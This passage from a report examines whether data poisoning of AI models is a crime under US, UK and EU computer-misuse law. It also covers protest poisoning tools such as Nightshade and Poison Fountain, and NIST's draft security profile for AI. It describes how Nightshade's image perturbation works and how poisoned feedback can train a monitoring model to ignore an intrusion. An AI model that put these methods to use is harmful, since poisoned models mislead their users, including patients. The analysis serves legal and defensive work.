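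How much a model must change to count as damaged in law is also unclear. The Fifth Circuit mentioned one trial court that looked for a system which "no longer operates as it did" and has "an unwanted characteristic", a description that fits a backdoored model well. Another court required some loss in the completeness or usability of data. Under that test, a defendant could argue that 250 false pages among 10 million leave the dataset complete and almost entirely usable, and the prosecution would have to focus on the model's wrong answers.

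In *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?*, Calo, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) doubted that existing law gives a clear answer in such cases. In one of their hypotheticals, a start-up trains a model to judge who is creditworthy and invites internet users to submit examples of behaviour and rate them from risky to risk-averse. A group of teenagers submits thousands of pictures of skateboarders and rates them all as risk-averse. One of them, whose social media page is full of skateboarding pictures, then gets a loan from the company and defaults.

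Calo and colleagues say the CFAA would certainly apply if the teenagers had broken into the system and changed the value of skateboarding by hand. But the teenagers only did what the start-up had invited them to do. On this view, they were "just playing by the rules", and the system's designer should bear the consequences of designing it badly.

The argument draws on *United States v. Kane*, a 2015 decision by a federal court in Nevada. The defendant had found that pressing a poker machine's buttons in a particular order made it declare him the winner. The court agreed that the machine was a protected computer but refused to extend liability to a player who had not circumvented any security. The decision is unpublished, which limits its value as a precedent.

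*Kane* is good authority that the teenagers committed no access offence, and *Van Buren* has since strengthened the point. *Kane* is weaker authority on whether they committed a damage offence. As Calo and colleagues describe it, the case depended on whether the player had got around a security measure, which the damage offence doesn't require. The player also exploited a flaw already in the machine, whereas the teenagers changed the model, which would go on misjudging other applicants after they had left.

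Other decisions suggest that an open channel is not a complete defence. Calo and colleagues cite a case in which people bombarded a business with emails and telephone calls. Anyone may send a company an email, yet the court found damage because the volume of messages reduced the company's ability to use its systems. That reasoning applies more readily to poisoning that makes a model generally unusable than to poisoning that uses a handful of targeted examples.

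The remaining part of Calo and colleagues' argument concerns permission. The start-up asked for opinions, and it is hard to prove that an opinion about skateboarders is false. The pharmacy company asks for facts, and it could strengthen its position by stating on the form that users may submit only corrections they believe to be true. After *Van Buren*, that statement may not be enough to make a user's access unauthorised, but it would still be evidence that nobody had permission to do the damage.

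The prosecution must also prove intent. A pharmacist who misremembers a dose and submits the wrong figure has committed no crime. Investigators usually can't tell from one false correction whether its author was mistaken or malicious, but 50 corrections that all pair the same odd product code with a missing maximum dose are hard to explain as mistakes. Attempts are also punishable under the act, so an attacker whose examples never got past the company's filters could still face charges.

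### A stolen login, false feedback and an encyclopedia edit

The table applies the three questions to attacks on the pharmacy company's data. The last column shows how the CFAA would probably apply, though no court is bound to accept that reading.

| Attack | Barrier bypassed? | Open channel misused? | Damage intended, without permission? | Likely position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False corrections sent through a stolen login | Yes | No, the channel was closed to the attacker | Yes, if the company can show intent | Access offence if the attacker obtained information; damage offence too |
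| False corrections sent through the user's own login | No | Yes | Arguable | Access offence unlikely; damage offence possible |
| Malicious edit to a public encyclopedia that the company later copies | No, unless the editor got around a block | Yes | Arguable for the encyclopedia, doubtful for the company | Uncertain |

A stolen login is the easiest case, even though the password works. In the Tenth Circuit's *Moxie Pest Control v. Nielsen* (2026), a sales executive at one pest-control company paid a man to join a rival and hand over his username and password. The executive then used them to copy confidential sales records. The court readily called this access without authorisation, and the defendants did not dispute it at that stage. Someone who bought a pharmacist's login to submit corrections would be in much the same position.

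Access is harder to judge when a colleague has freely lent the password. The Third Circuit held in 2025 that a former employee's sharing of a spreadsheet of passwords didn't support a CFAA claim. *Debt Collector Takes Computer Fraud Ruling To High Court* (Schliep, 2026) reported the complaint of the employer, a debt collection agency, that the judges had improperly narrowed the statute. A few days later, Justice Samuel Alito refused to suspend the ruling (Moreno, 2026, *Alito Rejects Bid To Pause 3rd Circ.'s Computer Fraud Ruling*). A company that tolerates shared accounts may later struggle to show that a particular person had no right to use one.

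The law becomes uncertain when the attacker and the victim never deal with each other, as in the encyclopedia edit. Wikipedia lets people edit most articles without an account, so an ordinary vandal bypasses no access control, though a banned editor who gets around a block arguably bypasses one. The edit makes the article less accurate, which could count as damage to information on Wikipedia's servers. But the site is designed to handle bad edits and keeps every earlier version, so a volunteer can undo the edit with one click, and a court might hesitate to call it a federal crime.

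The attacker's real target is a developer who will copy the article. The word "transmission" is hard to apply here, because the developer's own software fetches the text. A prosecutor could reply that an attacker who times an edit to get into the next published copy has knowingly caused the text to travel. Calo and colleagues considered a similar problem, in which someone defaces a stop sign to mislead a driverless car. They thought it "a stretch" to treat a small change to something a sensor happens to come across as a transmission comparable to flooding a server. The same difficulty arises when people alter pages on their own websites, and they don't even break a host's rules.

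### Suing the attacker

A company that can't interest a prosecutor may sue instead. The CFAA allows a civil claim by anyone who suffers "damage or loss" from a violation if the conduct involves one of several listed factors, usually a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. A lawsuit over the medicines assistant could also rely on the potential impairment of medical care, which requires no minimum loss. The company must sue within two years of the act or of discovering the damage.

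Courts have disagreed about what counts as a loss since *Van Buren*, in which the Supreme Court remarked that the definitions of damage and loss focus on "technological harms", such as the corruption of files. Some courts took this to mean that a company can't recover the cost of an investigation unless the intruder harmed its data or systems. The trial court in *Moxie* dismissed the claim on this ground because the intruder had copied records without altering them.

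The Tenth Circuit reversed the decision, pointing out that Congress defined loss broadly, as "any reasonable cost" that a victim bears, and gave incident response and damage assessment as examples. Most violations of the act involve no damage to a computer, so it would be odd to compensate only victims whose computers were damaged. The judges counted money spent on identifying the intruder or the method of entry, but excluded money spent on finding out how a competitor used the stolen information.

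In *Tenth Circuit Broadens CFAA 'Loss' Beyond Technological Harm*, McCarthy criticises the ruling as circular because a company that objects to someone's access can hire an investigator, spend $5,000 and so create the loss it needs to sue. He fears that platforms will use this against researchers, journalists and makers of useful add-on software. He expected the Ninth Circuit to take up the issue in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, and its decision could leave the appeals courts openly divided.

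The disagreement matters less for poisoning than for copying. Poisoned data is a technological harm on almost any definition, and the act expressly counts the cost of restoring data or a system to its earlier condition, which should include the cost of cleaning the dataset and retraining the model. *Moxie* helps most when an intruder has used a stolen login and the company spends heavily checking its data but finds nothing wrong.

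The ruling doesn't help a company that can't prove a violation. If the false corrections came from a user's own login, the company still has to prove intentional damage before the amount it spent becomes relevant. It may do better with a claim for breach of contract. Siva Kumar and colleagues mention that option, along with state-law claims for interfering with a business.

### Laws built around interference

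Several legal systems make it an offence to interfere with data or impair a computer, so whether a poisoning attack is illegal there depends less on the meaning of "access".

Section 3 of the United Kingdom's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is the broadest of the provisions discussed here. It applies to a person who does an unauthorised act in relation to a computer, knows that the act is unauthorised, and either intends to impair the operation of a computer or program or the reliability of data, or is reckless about doing so. An act is unauthorised if the person is not responsible for the computer and does not have consent to the act from someone who is. The maximum sentence is ten years.

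"Reliability" fits poisoning better than "damage", since poisoned data can be complete and readable but wrong. The section also provides that the intention need not relate to any particular computer or data, which removes much of the difficulty with the encyclopedia. The malicious edit would be the unauthorised act, and the prosecution could rely on the editor's intention to impair whatever models later learned from it. The prosecution would still have to show that the editor knew the site's operator did not consent.

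English judges have rejected a version of the argument that the attacker merely used the system as its owner intended. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager sent about five million emails to his former employer. A lower court found no case to answer, reasoning that a mail server exists to receive email. The High Court disagreed, holding that the owner's implied consent did not extend to messages sent to disrupt the system. The case arose under an earlier version of section 3, but its reasoning about consent would apply readily to a correction form.

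The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention on Cybercrime (2001), which the United States has joined, separates the offences more clearly. Article 2 requires countries to outlaw access "without right". Article 4, on data interference, covers intentionally damaging, deleting, deteriorating, altering or suppressing computer data without right, and lets countries limit the offence to cases of serious harm. Article 5, on system interference, covers seriously hindering a computer system, including by "inputting" data.

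The difference in wording matters because a poisoner often adds new records without changing the old ones. "Inputting" appears only in the article that requires serious hindrance, and a backdoor that affects a few answers hardly hinders the system. The prosecution would have to argue that the new records altered the dataset as a whole, or that training on them altered the model's parameters, which are themselves computer data. The convention's official commentary partly supports the second argument. It defines alteration as a change to existing data, but includes changes caused by introducing a virus.

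The European Union's Directive 2013/40 requires member states to adopt similar offences, at least for cases that are not minor, and leaves the same gap between adding data and altering it. Its rule on illegal access comes close to *Van Buren* because the offender must infringe a security measure, and the preamble adds that breaking terms of service should not be the sole basis for a prosecution. Conduct is "without right" if the system's owner or another rightholder did not authorise it, or if national law does not permit it.

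A user who submits false corrections would therefore face the greatest legal risk in the United Kingdom. In the United States and the EU, the outcome would depend more on how a court interpreted "damage" or "altering". In all three jurisdictions, a prosecution that focused on interference would be more likely to succeed than one that treated the feedback as unauthorised access.

### Whether the law needs changing

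Courts have had few chances to decide whether a poisoning attack is unauthorised access. By September 2022, MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, had collected 15 case studies of attacks on AI systems. Only the Tay chatbot case resembled a real attack of a kind that academic researchers study. The AI Incident Database had one clear case of malicious poisoning, in which image searches for "Jewish baby stroller" returned offensive results. Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) give these counts in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*. They add that victims have reasons to keep quiet and that MITRE's list is probably a severe undercount.

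Neither they, nor Siva Kumar and colleagues, nor Calo and colleagues cite a prosecution or civil suit over poisoned training data. They reason from cases about deleted files, floods of email and a poker machine. In a closer example from China, ByteDance sued an intern it had dismissed for sabotaging a model's training, reportedly seeking 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). However, that dispute concerned tampering with code, so it does not resolve the harder questions about data.

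Musser and colleagues wrote their report after a workshop that Georgetown University and Stanford University organised in July 2022. Most participants agreed that there was "no need at this time" to amend anti-hacking laws to deal with attacks on AI. They accepted that some attacks may fall outside the CFAA because they involve no unauthorised access. But they feared that an offence of "AI hacking" would be too broad, as critics have long said of the CFAA. They also thought that other laws already covered most malicious attacks, and they preferred to see how courts handled the first cases.

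They mention other laws, such as endangerment for attacks that injure people and wire fraud for attacks that cause financial loss. Wire fraud law punishes schemes to get money or property by deception over electronic communications, so it would suit the teenager who took out the loan but not someone who poisons a model to spread propaganda or embarrass its maker. The damage offence may be the only serious charge available against such an attacker, and its application to training data is untested.

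Relying on fraud law also creates legal risk for researchers, who sometimes have to feed false information to a system to test it. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) lists generative AI research among the work that may involve false representations. In May 2022, the US Department of Justice told its lawyers to decline CFAA prosecutions of good-faith security research. The policy does not stop a company from suing, and a future administration could withdraw it.

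Calo and colleagues want Congress to clarify the CFAA so that prosecutors have less discretion, and to exempt research into the resilience of AI systems. They don't ask for a new crime of poisoning. They worry that a court which punished the person who defaced the stop sign would struggle to explain why wearing make-up that defeats facial recognition is lawful. Their third proposal, which concerns the victim's responsibilities, is that regulators should put pressure on companies whose systems are too easy to trick.

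Neither side favours a broad new offence, so their positions are closer than they look. *Van Buren* has since addressed part of Calo and colleagues' concern about prosecutors, at least for access offences. The workshop's advice to wait is reasonable for false feedback, which courts can consider under the damage offence. It is less satisfactory for researchers, who face legal risk in the meantime. An exemption for good-faith testing would help them without criminalising any more conduct.

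Siva Kumar and colleagues give another reason not to expect much from stricter law. They argue that determined attackers ignore terms of service while honest researchers read them and stay away, so broad terms can amount to a "legalistic form of security theater". If companies can't rely on such terms to invoke criminal law, they have more reason to build technical barriers. For the pharmacy company, that means giving each user an individual login and disabling it when the user leaves or abuses it. These measures make poisoning harder and make it easier to prove afterwards that someone bypassed a barrier.

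## Judging people who poison content they publish themselves

Individual logins don't stop someone from poisoning a page they own. Suppose a retired pharmacist runs a blog about medicines and has asked AI companies not to copy it. She adds pages of false doses and hides the links where only software will find them. The pharmacy company's scraper ignores her request and collects the pages. She didn't break into any system, and nobody made the company take her pages. This is the hardest case for anyone who wants to treat poisoning as unauthorised access. Artists, programmers and pranksters now openly do versions of it.

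### How Nightshade alters an image

Text-to-image models learn from pictures paired with captions. Nightshade, a free program from the University of Chicago, alters an artist's pictures so that a model trained on them learns to associate a word with the wrong image. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) started from the observation that even a vast dataset has few pictures of any one thing. In a popular set of 600 million captioned images, more than 92% of nouns were each associated with less than 0.04% of the images.

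To make the word "dog" produce cats, the program takes a real photograph of a dog and asks an open image model for a typical picture of a cat. It then looks for a small change to the photograph, δ, that solves

minimise D(F(*x* + δ), F(*a*)), keeping the visible size of δ below a limit *p*

Here *x* is the dog photograph and *a* is the cat picture. F is the part of an image model that turns a picture into numbers describing its content, and D measures how far apart two sets of numbers are. A person looking at the result still sees a dog, but a model in training gets the caption "dog" with the numbers for a cat. After enough of these pairs, the model draws cats when a user asks for dogs.

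Shan and colleagues tested Nightshade on four models of the time. They updated three released models, including Stable Diffusion XL, with 100,000 clean images plus the altered ones, and trained a fourth from scratch on a million. The attack worked 70–80% of the time with 50 altered images and more than 84% of the time with 200. A simpler attack, captioning cat pictures as dogs, needed 500 to 1,000 images to work. A filter that compares pictures with their captions caught 89% of those mislabelled pictures but only 47% of Nightshade's.

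The damage spread to related words, so a model poisoned on "dog" also failed on "puppy" and "husky". When the researchers poisoned 250 words at once in Stable Diffusion XL, with 100 images each, its pictures of unrelated things got much worse too. But that took 25,000 altered images, about a fifth of the training data if the clean set was the usual 100,000. In a dataset of billions, a fifth would be hundreds of millions of images.

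Nightshade also needs more altered images as the clean data grows, unlike the attack in the 250-document experiment, which needed a roughly fixed number of documents. In the model trained from scratch, the number needed rose in proportion to the clean images, at about 2% of those related to the targeted word. This makes sense because ordinary data contains many images of dogs but almost no backdoor triggers. If 0.1% of 600 million images are related to "dog", an attacker might need 12,000 altered images or more.

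Glaze, an earlier tool from the same university, has the narrower aim of hindering people who fine-tune their own copy of a model on 10 or 20 pictures by one artist to imitate that artist's style. Nightshade targets the shared model, so a successful attack affects everyone who uses that model. *Glaze* (2023) reported more than 740,000 downloads in the tool's first few months, and the University of Cambridge later put the total for both tools at almost nine million.

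### How well the protection has lasted

Nightshade's developers warned at its release that AI companies would probably find ways around it (MediaNama, 2024). *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) found that a person determined to copy a style could get past the related tool Glaze, and that Glaze 2.0 did no better in a follow-up test on one cartoonist's work.

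Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding*, retrained the encoder, the component that compresses each image before the model learns from it. Nightshade corrupted a model with the standard encoder even when altered images were a small share of the data, but a model with the retrained encoder resisted the attack. The developer doesn't need to know which images are poisoned, which is useful because cleaning every image in a large dataset is expensive.

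Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, trained a detector on poisoned examples they had made with the public tools. It recognised 99.98% of Nightshade images, raised no false alarms on clean ones, and could then remove the alteration. By 2026, defeating many protection schemes no longer required such special-purpose software. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, removed several kinds of protection by prompting ordinary image models with instructions such as "Denoise the image". Their eight case studies covered watermarks, deepfakes and style copying, not attacks on a shared model, so the result is only indirect evidence about Nightshade. They also point out that someone who wants to copy a picture can wait for better tools, while the artist gets only one chance to protect it.

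These results weaken one of the arguments for Nightshade. Shan and colleagues had suggested that developers who learned to detect the altered images would leave them out, making the alteration work as a "do-not-train" mark. But a developer with a tool that removes the alteration can train on the images anyway. However, researchers have demonstrated the damage only on models they poisoned themselves, so it remains unclear whether Nightshade has ever harmed a commercial model.

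### Poison Fountain

The organisers of Poison Fountain, launched in January 2026, call machine intelligence a threat to the human species and write that "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Landymore (2026) reports in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that they supply links that website owners can hide in their pages. A crawler that follows a link receives a practically endless stream of computer code with logic errors and other bugs. An unnamed member told The Register that participants work for major US AI companies, and called the project a weapon.

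At the launch, nobody outside the project knew how many sites would join or whether AI companies would filter the code out. Ten months later, *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) noted that nobody had yet measured what deployed text and code tools of this kind produce. Its researchers collected the feed and checked whether the code would pass the filters behind StarCoder2, an open model that writes programs, if someone uploaded it to public repositories. This tests whether the code could enter a dataset. It doesn't show whether the code would make a trained model worse, and neither does the project's "endless stream".

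Other people have built tools that use the feed. A program named Miasma forwards crawlers' requests to it, and *Anti-AI in the Wild* describes software that packages poisoned code into repositories and uploads them to GitHub, the main site for sharing code. These uploads put poisoned code outside a person's own pages, and programmers who never agreed to take part in a dispute with AI companies may also copy it.

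*Discourse Poison Fountain*, an unaffiliated add-on for online forums, has a safer default. It lists the poisoned pages in the forum's robots.txt, a file that specifies which parts of a site crawlers should avoid, so a crawler that obeys the file never receives the poison.

### Groups that post false facts

Other people poison their content without software. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) described a Reddit group that had gained 46,000 followers since January by posting invented news for AI systems to pick up. For a time, DuckDuckGo's AI search summary included members' claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies on June 7, 2026. Wilkowski's *AI poisoning* (2026) similarly reports that in February, Google's AI Overviews still described a top-hatted, Cantonese-speaking cat named Sir Mewlington Von Pissbreath.

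DuckDuckGo's summary is much more likely to have repeated the rabies story because of search than because of training, although AdNews wrote that the model had "absorbed" it. The story was recent, and the summary had apparently stopped repeating it within about ten weeks. There is no sign that the posts also got through the crawling, extraction and filtering that *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* measured for web comments.

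Reddit's spokesperson said the company had taken no action against the group because its posts were "clearly satire". The members don't own the site, but its owner knows what they are doing and allows it, so their position is closer to the blogger's than to a Wikipedia vandal's.

Hostile organisations also poison content they publish themselves. The OECD's *Russian Disinformation Campaign Targets AI Systems via Fake Websites* (2026), an incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, attributes thousands of fake websites and Wikipedia clones to the Kremlin-linked Social Design Agency. Like the blogger, the agency writes falsehoods on sites it controls and leaves others to collect them, but unlike her, it wants crawlers to visit.

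### Self-defence, protest and harm to bystanders

Supporters of Nightshade describe it as self-defence. In the University of Chicago's *Fighting back against AI piracy with Ben Zhao and Heather Zheng*, Zhao, who leads the project, calls companies' opt-out lists a "mirage of consent" because an artist has no technical way to prove that a company ignored the list. On this view, Nightshade can harm only companies that take the pictures.

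The Nightshade project's official aim, as MediaNama quoted it, is "not to break models" but to make training on unlicensed pictures more expensive. Shawn Shan was blunter in The Markup's *Meet Nightshade, a Tool Empowering Artists to Fight Back Against AI* (2023), saying that the altered data "will damage your model if you take my data". The statements are consistent if the damage is meant as a threat to make companies negotiate. The threat covers only future copying, since Nightshade can't affect pictures that a company has already collected.

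The self-defence argument doesn't account for the harm to other people, such as the users who get wrong answers from a poisoned model even though they didn't take the publisher's content. With Nightshade, that harm is usually a useless picture, but the blogger's false doses could reach a patient.

Thomson, a researcher in visual communication, and co-authors compare poisoning to make-up that defeats facial recognition, and defend poisoning as a response to an intrusion on moral rights. But poisoning needs a stronger justification than the make-up does, because it changes the model for everyone, while the make-up protects its wearer without changing the recognition system.

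In Stuff's *In the face of rampant AI, is data poisoning a new form* (2026), three academics at Monash University place poisoning in the tradition of Rosa Parks and of farm workers who broke machinery. They quote the philosopher John Rawls, who thought that civil disobedience could stabilise a constitutional system even though it is illegal by definition. They argue that poisoning may be ethical even where it is a crime, if governments let AI companies violate rights to privacy, copyright or secure work. They concede that people's excessive trust in AI systems is a serious problem, because it means poisoning may add to the harms it protests against.

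Rawls's account is more demanding than the article suggests. He thought civil disobedience had to be public and that those who engaged in it should be willing to accept the legal consequences. Parks acted in full view of others. Although the alteration itself is hidden, an artist who announces that she has treated her whole portfolio with Nightshade comes fairly close to this standard, whereas an anonymous engineer who supplies disguised bugs for strangers to distribute does not.

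Wilkowski doubts that these methods count as resistance. He argues that protective tools help only the individuals who know about them, and that companies adapt. An effective attack would have to make AI useless across the board, at least in some critical uses. But a campaign strong enough to force a company to change could hurt the people who rely on its products. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* also warns of "a huge risk of collateral damage". Widespread protest poisoning would give cover to criminals too, since a fraudster can use the same public tools and, if caught, claim to be protesting.

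The self-defence argument is strongest for an artist who alters her own pictures, says so, and asks crawlers to stay away. It weakens as the falsehoods become more dangerous and as the poison spreads to other people's sites. It also depends partly on whether training on copyrighted material is legal, and courts in the United States are still working out when such training is fair use. If it turns out to be lawful, artists may still have a moral complaint, but they could no longer claim to be resisting an illegal act.

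### When the crawler fetches the poison

The blogger uses only her own computer, so the access offence in the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act does not apply. The damage offence could still apply, but only if she knowingly caused a transmission and thereby intentionally damaged a computer without authorisation.

She would have a weak argument that the company caused the transmission because its scraper requested the page. A page that infects visitors with a virus also does nothing until a browser requests it, and nobody would blame the visitor. She could better argue that the company's later choices caused the damage. A virus can do harm on arrival, but the false doses were harmless until the company let them through its filters and trained on them. A court could decide that these choices break the causal link between her page and the damaged model. It could equally decide that she foresaw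 them and was counting on them.

The method of delivery probably matters too. An artist who posts an altered picture on a public website shows it to everyone, so it is a stretch to say she sent it to a crawler. A site owner whose server recognises crawlers and feeds them specially made text comes much closer to transmitting it.

In the United Kingdom, the offence of impairing a computer also covers causing someone else to carry out the act, so prosecutors could avoid the argument about transmission. They would still have to persuade a court that the company's own training run was an unauthorised act that the blogger caused.

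The company ignored her robots.txt file, which complicates its complaint. The law firm Ropes & Gray explains that such a file can't enforce its own instructions, and that scraping public pages is probably not unauthorised access under American law. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, the Ninth Circuit took that view of public profiles, though LinkedIn later won on breach of contract. Contract claims are strongest when visitors have clicked to accept the terms. Some scholars argue that robots.txt can create a contract, or give enough notice to support a claim in tort. The company may therefore have wronged the blogger without committing a computer crime.

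A legal claim against the company entitles the blogger to sue it, but not to damage its model. In the case of the IT manager who deleted backups, the Fifth Circuit asked whether the system's owner had permitted the particular act of damage. A company doesn't give that permission by ignoring a robots file. But the company's failure to obey the file does help her as evidence about cause and purpose. A crawler that obeyed would never have received the false doses, and the blogger can say that she wanted crawlers to stay out. In a civil case, a judge might well conclude that the company brought much of the loss on itself.

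This reasoning is weaker when the developer got the page from an archive such as Common Crawl and never saw the refusal, and weaker still if the victim is a researcher. Tori Noble, writing for Techdirt in June 2026, defends automated access to public pages because journalists, watchdogs and the Internet Archive depend on it. Poison meant for AI companies can also end up in the pages these groups collect.

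Declared intent matters a good deal, because prosecutors must prove intent and usually struggle to. Poison Fountain's organisers have published theirs. A site owner who read that statement before adding the links would find it hard to claim that any damage was accidental. An artist who uses Nightshade in the hope that companies will leave her pictures alone has a more plausible defence, though Shan's remark about damaging models would not help her. Even with a hostile statement, prosecutors must still prove that a transmission took place and that a model was damaged, except perhaps in a charge of attempt.

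### Acting without knowing the motive

A security team can rarely tell from a page why somebody wrote it. False doses from the blogger, a prankster and a foreign agency look the same in the dataset and have the same effect on the assistant. The team should therefore judge the data by what it could do to the model, and remove the blogger's pages as promptly as it would remove a criminal's.

Respecting refusals is partly a security measure. If the pharmacy company's scraper obeys robots.txt, it avoids pages like the blogger's and any forum that runs the Poison Fountain add-on with its default settings. Ropes & Gray also advises scrapers to obey these files, terms of use and technical blocks to reduce legal risk. The company should apply the same rule to archived copies by checking whether the original site refused AI crawlers. If a tool like LightShed finds protected pictures, the developer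 should leave them out instead of training on cleaned versions, because it still wouldn't have the owner's permission.

Obeying publishers' requests not to crawl their pages will not protect the company from everyone who poisons content. The Social Design Agency has no reason to turn crawlers away, so pages that allow crawling need just as much checking.

Lawyers should decide whether to complain to the police, sue or write to the site's owner, but the removal should not wait for their decision. The security team can help by recording what the scraper collected and when, along with the text of the site's robots file and terms that day. In the blogger's case, the lawyers may prefer to take no action, since the same record would show that the company had ignored her refusal.

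## Adapting an existing security framework to training data

Every week, the pharmacy company's security team has to decide which pages to remove, whose corrections to accept and what to record. Most organisations already make decisions like these under a security framework, with assigned staff, a budget and audits. The company can extend its existing framework to cover training data or build a separate one for AI.

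### Whether AI needs a framework of its own

Musser and colleagues, whose workshop advised against new hacking laws, also took up this question. They set out four differences between vulnerabilities in AI and in ordinary software:

1. An AI vulnerability generally comes from a complex interaction between the training data and the training algorithm. Developers often can't predict it before they train the model, and they can't test every possible input afterwards.
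2. Repairing the model may mean retraining it, which can be expensive or impossible. Retraining may also make the model worse at its ordinary work.
3. A vulnerability may exist only briefly, or only in some copies of a model. The pharmacy company retrains every week, so an attack that works on one version may fail on the next, and so may a fix.
4. It is often unclear what counts as a vulnerability. Someone who wears sunglasses makes facial recognition harder, but few people would call that an attack. The company has the same difficulty with a wrong correction, which may be sabotage or a slip.

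Because of these differences, Musser and colleagues expected organisations to keep using more systems with known faults, and to put more effort into limiting harm than into removing the faults. They still recommended extending existing cybersecurity processes, since these are meant to be general enough to cover new kinds of vulnerability. This recommendation reflects the majority view at the workshop, and not every author necessarily endorses it.

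In *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 report for Harvard's Belfer Center, Marcus Comiter argued for treating attacks on AI separately from other cyberattacks. He said they are fundamentally different because they exploit algorithmic limitations that nobody can currently fix, rather than mistakes in code. He wanted regulators to set up dedicated "AI security compliance" programmes. His argument is strong for poisoning, because an organisation can pass every conventional check while training on poisoned data, and passing may make its staff less suspicious of the data.

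If a stranger uses a stolen login to submit false corrections to the pharmacy company, the company's existing framework already includes most of the measures it needs, such as stronger logins, activity records and a procedure for closing accounts. A separate AI framework would have to repeat these measures, and the teams running the two frameworks might each assume that the other was watching the login.

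If a pharmacist submitted the false corrections through their own login, a conventional audit would find nothing wrong, because the login would be valid, the form properly filled in and the stored files untouched. Comiter's objection holds here, but the remedies are familiar. Banks have long required a second person to approve large payments and limited what one employee can authorise, and the company can do the same with corrections.

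Extending the existing framework is therefore the better choice for most organisations, provided they rewrite the controls and don't just declare that the old ones apply. Comiter's proposal is closer to this than it first appears, because he modelled it on the payment card industry's security rules and included ordinary IT reforms. Some work needs its own specialists, such as searching a trained model for backdoors, which has no close equivalent in conventional security. Organisations can also use documents written only for AI, such as the UK's code of practice and the related ETSI standard, as long as one team applies them together with everything else.

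### NIST's framework and its draft profile for AI

The Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 divides its six functions into categories, and the categories into 106 subcategories. Each subcategory is a one-sentence outcome with a code. PR.DS-01, for example, belongs to the data security category of the "protect" function, and its outcome is that the organisation protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of stored data. The framework is voluntary. NIST publishes "community profiles" that rank the outcomes and add advice for particular settings.

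NIST IR 8596, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), is still a draft. It has three focus areas. "Secure" covers protecting AI systems, including their data and suppliers. "Defend" covers using AI to protect an organisation, and "Thwart" covers resisting attackers who use AI. Training data comes mainly under Secure.

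Every outcome has a proposed priority in each area: 1 (high), 2 (moderate) or 3 (foundational). A 3 means that the outcome is usually less urgent, not that an organisation can ignore it. The numbers don't measure difficulty. Megas and colleagues call rating the outcomes "a subjective exercise" and expect organisations to adjust the priorities.

The table gives the advice that bears most directly on poisoning.

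| Outcome | Priority under Secure | Advice on training data |
|---|---|---|
| GV.SC-01, supply chain programme | 2 | Give the provenance of data as much weight as the origin of software and hardware; treat all training data as part of the supply chain |
| GV.SC-03, supply chain risk in wider risk management | 1 | Treat data as seriously as the software supply chain |
| ID.AM-07, data inventories | 1 | Maintain the provenance of datasets and record changes made in memory during training; modified data may be a sign of poisoning |
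| ID.RA-04, impact and likelihood of threats | 1 | Include data poisoning among the new methods of attack |
| ID.RA-07, managing changes | 2 | Put training data under version control; it may be impossible to predict a change's effect without making it and testing the model |
| PR.DS-01, stored data | 1 | Use the same safeguards as for other software, such as encryption and backups |
| PR.DS-11, backups | 2 | Keep tested backups of clean datasets and validated models, to recover from poisoning |
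| RS.AN-07, incident data | 1 | Record which version of the dataset trained the model, when, and with what settings |

The advice on provenance is good, and a company that followed it could find out which models had learned from a bad source. The advice on integrity is much weaker. Megas and colleagues write that if someone tampers with the data, "models will not train well". That is true of tampering that degrades the model generally, but not of backdoors. Encryption and backups also don't help against a false page that the company collected itself, because they protect the page from later changes and preserve it as it was collected.

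Backups help only if the company has a copy made before the poisoning. Megas and colleagues recognise part of this problem under another outcome (PR.IR-03). They warn that earlier versions of a model may share a newly discovered fault, which makes it hard to produce a resistant replacement.

Megas and colleagues give their most concrete example of poisoning under Defend. A model monitors a network for intruders and keeps learning from daily activity. An attacker repeatedly sets off its alarm without doing any damage, until the model learns to classify the behaviour as harmless and stops alerting staff. The attacker can then use that behaviour in a real attack. Megas and colleagues advise either turning off continuous learning or validating the data before the model learns from it. This advice also applies to the pharmacy company's weekly corrections, which are open to the same kind of manipulation.

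### The draft's status and its new name

NIST published the draft on December 16, 2025, and accepted comments until January 30, 2026. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants at a January workshop raised the profile's stability, the need for consistent terms and the usefulness of worked examples. NIST held three more online sessions in April and May. In mid-November, the project page still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments" and had no later draft. The pharmacy company can use the draft as advice, but should tie its records to the outcome codes, which come from the finished framework and are less likely to change.

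NIST's project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, now has a different name from the draft, with "SI" standing for "super intelligence". President Trump signed an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" on September 29, 2026, as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. NIST last changed its general page on the subject, *Super intelligence* (2017), the following day.

Only the vocabulary seems to have changed. The project page describes the same three areas and links to the draft under its original title. It also applies the new name to the spring sessions, which took place months before the order. "Superintelligence" usually means an intellect beyond human ability, but the draft also covers search engines and recommendation systems. Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's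 superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies still wrote "AI" in December, so searches for federal guidance should include both terms.

### From outcomes to controls

The Cybersecurity Framework describes results to achieve. NIST lists specific safeguards in a much longer catalogue, Special Publication 800-53, which contains more than 1,000 controls and optional enhancements. US federal agencies must use it, and many other organisations choose to. An "overlay" adapts a selection of these controls to a particular technology or setting.

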